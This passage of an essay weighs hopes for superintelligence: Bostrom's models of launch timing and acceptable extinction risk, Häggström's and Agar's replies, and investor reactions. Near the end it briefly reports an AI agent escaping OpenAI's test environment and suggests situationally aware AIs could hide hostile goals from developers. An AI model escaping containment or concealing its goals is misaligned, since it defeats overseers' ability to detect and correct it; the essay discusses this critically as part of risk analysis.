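The 1,000 years can dominate the sum even if a person is not confident of getting them. Suppose the same person thinks success has a 10 per cent chance of bringing 1,000 years and a 90 per cent chance of bringing 50. The average is 145 years, so the limit is about 72 per cent. They would accept a risk far above 20 per cent for a benefit they think is unlikely.

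### Benefits that can wait

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started from a far larger hope but recommended caution. He imagined people settling the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies with about ten trillion stars. If each star could support ten billion people, more than ten trillion potential lives would be lost for every second of delay in settling the supercluster. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be vastly greater.

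This argument favors reducing the risk of extinction over haste, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades wastes a tiny part of what is available, while extinction wastes all of it. If people could use the galaxies for a billion years, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth ten million years of delay. Bostrom put the figure at "over 10 million years".

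He assumed that a life that has not begun counts as much as one in progress, that a happy life in the distant future matters as much as one today, and that the goodness of separate lives can be added together. Many people reject the first assumption, because someone who never exists cannot miss out on anything.

Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" version, in which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will exist anyway. Extinction would then be a terrible disaster, but one comparable to world poverty or disease, unless people alive today might live long enough to enjoy the distant future. He thought it would be overconfident to put the chance of that below about 1 per cent, and the benefit could be so large that even a 1 per cent chance mattered. Someone with this view would have to weigh the risk of extinction against the risk of dying of old age first, and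 would care much more about speed.

A larger hope doesn't always make people more reckless. Hopes for humanity's descendants can still be fulfilled if superintelligence is delayed while researchers work on safety, but people who hope to escape their own death need it to arrive before they die.

### When to launch

More than twenty years later, Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) returned to the people who face that deadline. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal. Others had compared it to Russian roulette, but someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people now die every day without superintelligence.

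He supposes that medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. People would then live for another 1,400 years on average, compared with 40 now. On these figures, launching superintelligence immediately would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of extinction was below 97 per cent.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. People could also wait for safety research, so he asks how long they should wait. In his model, someone with 40 years left has about a 2.5 per cent chance of dying during each year of waiting. Suppose the risk from superintelligence starts at 20 per cent and researchers remove a fifth of the remaining risk each year. The first year of waiting lowers the risk by four percentage points, which is more than the 2.5 per cent chance of dying that year. After three years the risk is about 10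 per cent, and another year would remove only about two points, so under these assumptions it is better to launch then than to keep waiting.

His formula also shows how much the best wait depends on the size of the hoped-for benefit. The table gives this wait in four cases, with the remaining risk at launch in brackets.

| Risk now | Share of remaining risk removed each year | If success brings 1,400 years | If success brings 60 years |
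|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | Launch now (5%) | 2 years (3%) |
| 20% | 5% | Launch now (20%) | 12 years (11%) |
| 20% | 20% | 3 years (10%) | 8 years (3%) |
| 80% | 5% | 18 years (32%) | 39 years (11%) |

In the second case, someone who hopes for 1,400 years should launch at once, because safety research is too slow to be worth waiting for. If success brings only 60 years, they have launched twelve years too early and accepted almost twice the risk they should have.

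Bostrom adjusts the model to account for people's dislike of risk and their tendency to care less about the distant future. Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, even though their average remaining life would be the same. Allowing for this makes the best wait longer. So does giving the distant future less weight, unless life after superintelligence would also be much better. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore tends to favour what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before releasing it.

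People would disagree about the date even if they agreed about every fact. With 1,000 years at stake, an 80-year-old with nine years left should accept a risk of up to 99 per cent, and a 20-year-old with sixty years left should accept up to 94 per cent. If superintelligence would add only ten years to each life, the limits would be 53 per cent for the 80-year-old and 14 per cent for the 20-year-old. Bostrom points out that sick and poor people also have more reason to hurry, and that giving their interests extra weight makes the best date earlier.

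The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström found all this alarming. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), he objects that Bostrom leaves out future generations, whom many living people care about, and says nothing about consent. He thinks an average person would find it absurd to be asked what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He wants a solid majority to consent first, but doesn't insist that everyone on Earth agree, since that would amount to a ban.

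Häggström is right that average life expectancy leaves out something important. Bostrom allows in a footnote that the risk can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. On that reading, a machine certain to kill 95 of every 100 people and give the other five 1,000 years each would pass the life-expectancy test, because the average is 50 years, but almost nobody would agree to build it.

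When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on a web forum, he advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he might never write the companion analysis that would include future generations. One commenter expected people to quote the paper loosely in favour of going faster anyway. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow ethical view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more complex and plausible one. That is a reasonable way to do philosophy, but Häggström worries about what happens if someone with the power to launch a superintelligence reads the paper less carefully.

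Selfish people may also undo the benefits of safety research. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and found that selfish people should accept a higher risk. Suppose a company's leaders would launch a machine if its chance of killing everyone were below 30 per cent, and theirs has a 40 per cent chance. If a new technique lowers that to 25 per cent, they will launch a machine they would otherwise have kept switched off.

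There is some evidence that large hopes affect decisions. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders cited a "much better world" when they explained why they were building superintelligence despite the danger. Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the promises of AGI turn extreme risk-taking into an ethical duty and make private companies seem the rightful guardians of humanity's future, so that democratic oversight looks like an obstacle. He analyses what leaders say, but does not measure whether any government regulated less because of it. But in November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, which no one would say if they were only maximising their own expected years of life.

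### Neglect, passivity and trust

Carrico and others complain that people who expect a machine to solve everything neglect current problems. Malaria, for example, kills about 600,000 people a year. Suppose a government cancels a programme that would have ended it in 2040, because officials expect superintelligence to do so by 2035. If superintelligence doesn't end malaria until 2050, about six million more people will have died.

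But this hope gives no reason to neglect people who are dying now. A child who dies of malaria next year can't benefit from a cure in 2035, and also loses the chance to live for centuries. The hope does give believers some reason to drop projects that would finish only after they expect superintelligence to arrive. There is little evidence that governments or charities have dropped projects for this reason.

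Taking superintelligence seriously has diverted money from poor people in at least one case. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, noted that donors were funding AI safety with money that would otherwise have gone to saving people from starvation. Fear was their main motive, but poor people lose the aid whether donors are hopeful or afraid. Whether the donors were right depends on how likely the danger was.

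A movement that expects a machine to put everything right may become passive. Yudkowsky tried to rule this out with his principle of "Activism", which defined a Singularitarian as someone who acts to bring the singularity about, not someone who merely believes in it. He graded effort at 25 per cent for helping when an opportunity turned up, 50 for looking for opportunities and 80 for planning and creating them. However, he admitted that for many members activism might at that point "consist simply of waiting for something to do". Few of them could write an AI, and the rest could do little except give money and spread the word.

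That left them dependent on whoever could build the machine. Reviewing Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2015, Goertzel recalled that many people around the Singularity Institute in its early years gave Yudkowsky "an almost transhuman status". He often heard that Yudkowsky might be the only person alive clever enough to make a superintelligence friendly. Goertzel was building his own AI and may not have been a neutral witness. If his account is accurate, the enthusiasts were relying on one man in his early twenties to notice his own mistakes. Yudkowsky did notice them in 2002, and by 2015 the institute was instead trying to build a community of researchers.

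The danger would be greater today, because the people making promises now run large companies. Häggström objects to the end of Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, where Amodei writes that humanity has a way of finding the strength it needs at the last minute and then adds, "We have no time to lose." Häggström thinks a man who writes like this might launch a superintelligence without asking anyone. This is a harsh reading of one paragraph in an essay mostly about risks. But few Americans trust AI companies to make such decisions.

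### Money

Investors can also lose money when their expectations fall. On 5 November 2026, technology shares had one of their worst days in years. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported falls of 9 per cent for the chip designer Nvidia, 15 per cent for its rival AMD and 12 per cent for CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. The large companies in the Nasdaq 100 index were on course to lose more than $2 trillion in value. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default rose to a record, so lenders were worried too.

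Investors had several reasons to sell AI stocks besides having hoped for too much from superintelligence. The Democrats had just won the midterm elections, and *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the falls to voters' support for limits on data centres. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30 per cent of the data-centre capacity that American companies were expected to add in 2028. Investors were also anxious about financing, building delays and whether spending on AI would pay off.

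Only the last of these is about hopes being too high, and it came up again a month later. When Nvidia's shares fell another 7 per cent on 4 December, investors were asking whether AI companies could earn enough to cover the cost of their infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *AI Revenue Questions Accompany Nearly 2% Nasdaq Composite Drop* (2026). AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis between the two falls, but share prices depend on profits, and AI companies can struggle to cover their infrastructure costs even when their systems exceed expectations in mathematics.

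Disappointed investors may also harm others by withdrawing funding. The government cuts to AI research in the 1970s must have stopped some useful work along with the rest. If exaggerated hopes led to similar cuts now, the more modest benefits of AI would come later.

### Hopes that are too low

Delaying superintelligence could also do harm. If it would cure most diseases and unjustified fear delayed it by ten years, hundreds of millions of people would die who could have lived. Their deaths would be hard to count or even notice, because most would be from illnesses that people already regard as normal.

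Bostrom lists many ways trying to pause AI could backfire. If people pause too early, they may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Research might move to less careful countries or to the military. Chips could keep improving during the pause, making progress afterwards more sudden and harder to control. A temporary pause might also become permanent, because there is always a reason to wait another year.

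In *Don't Worry about Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nicholas Agar (2016) argues that fear of superintelligence should not delay AI at all. He accepts that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, but he distinguishes unsolved problems that we have good reason to expect to solve from those that we don't. In 2015 the best electric car could travel 435 kilometres on one charge. Nobody could yet build one that could travel 600, but engineers had good reason to expect that they would if they kept improving batteries. Nobody had any such reason to expect a living Tyrannosaurus. It would make sense to plan for the better battery, but not for the dinosaur.

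Agar was right about the batteries, and within five years electric cars had passed a range of 600 kilometres. He puts the control of superintelligence in the same group because he expects AIs to learn to act in the world gradually. The first ones would be clumsy, so people would notice bad behaviour and correct it, as parents do with children. For example, if a cancer-research machine were trying to give people cancer, they would soon find out because it would recommend tobacco and sunbeds.

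Agar also thinks Bostrom's book confuses the claim that people could not stop a superintelligence that wanted to kill them with the claim that a superintelligence is likely to want to. He believes Bostrom's examples support only the first. Goertzel similarly complains that people often treat arguments showing that a terrible outcome is possible as if they showed it was likely. Enthusiasts make the same mistake when they go from saying that a superintelligence could end ageing to saying that it will.

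Ten years later, Agar's prediction looks half right. AI agents did arrive gradually, and their developers have caught some of them misbehaving, including the one that escaped from OpenAI's test environment in 2026. But he expected programmers to fix such faults by rewriting "any offending lines of code", and a modern neural network usually has no such line. His method also depends on programmers seeing the bad behaviour. Häggström points to growing evidence that current AIs are beginning to recognise their own situation, which could help a hostile AI hide its goals.

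Agar compares AI research to jogging. A run slightly raises your chance of a heart attack that morning, but the long-term benefits to your health make it worth the risk. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks no risk of extinction is acceptable. The comparison works less well for how much is at risk, because a jogger who dies leaves everyone else alive. Most of Agar's conclusion depends on his assumption that the danger is very small.

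Petersen gives a different reason to be less afraid. Even the goal of making paperclips is vague, because the machine has to know whether staples count, or paperclips too small to hold paper. Programmers could not settle every such question in advance, so a superintelligence would have to work out its own goal by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. It would also see no sharp line between itself, its later copies and its designers, so it would take the designers' intentions into account. Because the designers' goals are connected to other people's, it would eventually consider everybody's intentions. Petersen thinks this is close to ethical reasoning.

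Petersen's argument resembles the one the young Yudkowsky believed, but Petersen is much less sure of it. He admits that it might fail for a goal simple enough to specify exactly, and puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent. If the risk of extinction would otherwise be 50 per cent, his estimate lowers it to 35 per cent. That would change the mind of someone who expects 70 years and would accept a risk of up to 43 per cent. It would not change the mind of someone who expects 1,000 years, who would gamble at either risk, or someone who expects 50 years, who would refuse at either. Petersen concludes that people should "tread very carefully".

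### How to hope soberly

The simplest remedy is to make each claim separately and give it a date. "Superintelligence will end disease" could become "within five years of an AI that can do a leading biologist's work, three in ten drugs that enter human trials will reach patients, up from one in ten". People can check that prediction, and if it is wrong, they can lower their hopes for medicine without having to lower them for mathematics.

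Agar's distinction between the battery and the dinosaur also applies to benefits. Researchers already cure some cancers and understand many of the steps towards curing others, so it is reasonable to expect a powerful AI to cure more. Nobody has revived a frozen human or knows in any detail how to begin. A superintelligence might still find a way, but counting on that is not a good reason to accept a higher risk of extinction today.

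Anyone who uses a calculation to argue for launching superintelligence soon can repeat it with a much smaller benefit, such as 60 years of life instead of 1,400. If launching still makes sense, the decision doesn't depend on the largest benefit people hope for. Otherwise, they have to defend the claim that the benefit would be that large.

Nielsen (2024), the physicist from the 1998 debate, recommends considering a technology's benefits and dangers together in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* He expects superintelligence to speed up science greatly by removing many of today's obstacles, though he thinks new ones will appear. But an AI that understands biology well enough to design cures could also help someone design a plague, even if it obeys every instruction. Nielsen quotes a 1955 essay in which John von Neumann wrote that useful and harmful techniques lie too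 close together for anyone to separate them. Von Neumann thought it unreasonable to expect a "novel cure-all", and asked instead for "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

Bostrom's most useful suggestion is to replace a launch date with a rule about evidence. In one of his models, the chance that a new superintelligence causes a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, so the starting estimate is the average, 50 per cent. Researchers then run a safety test, which the machine is as likely to fail as it is to cause a catastrophe. The estimated risk falls to about 20 per cent if the machine passes and rises to about 80 per cent if it fails, so a single test can matter more than years of argument about the starting estimate.

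But testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their plans based on the results. Yudkowsky would not have been willing in 1998, because his dedication did not depend on the odds.
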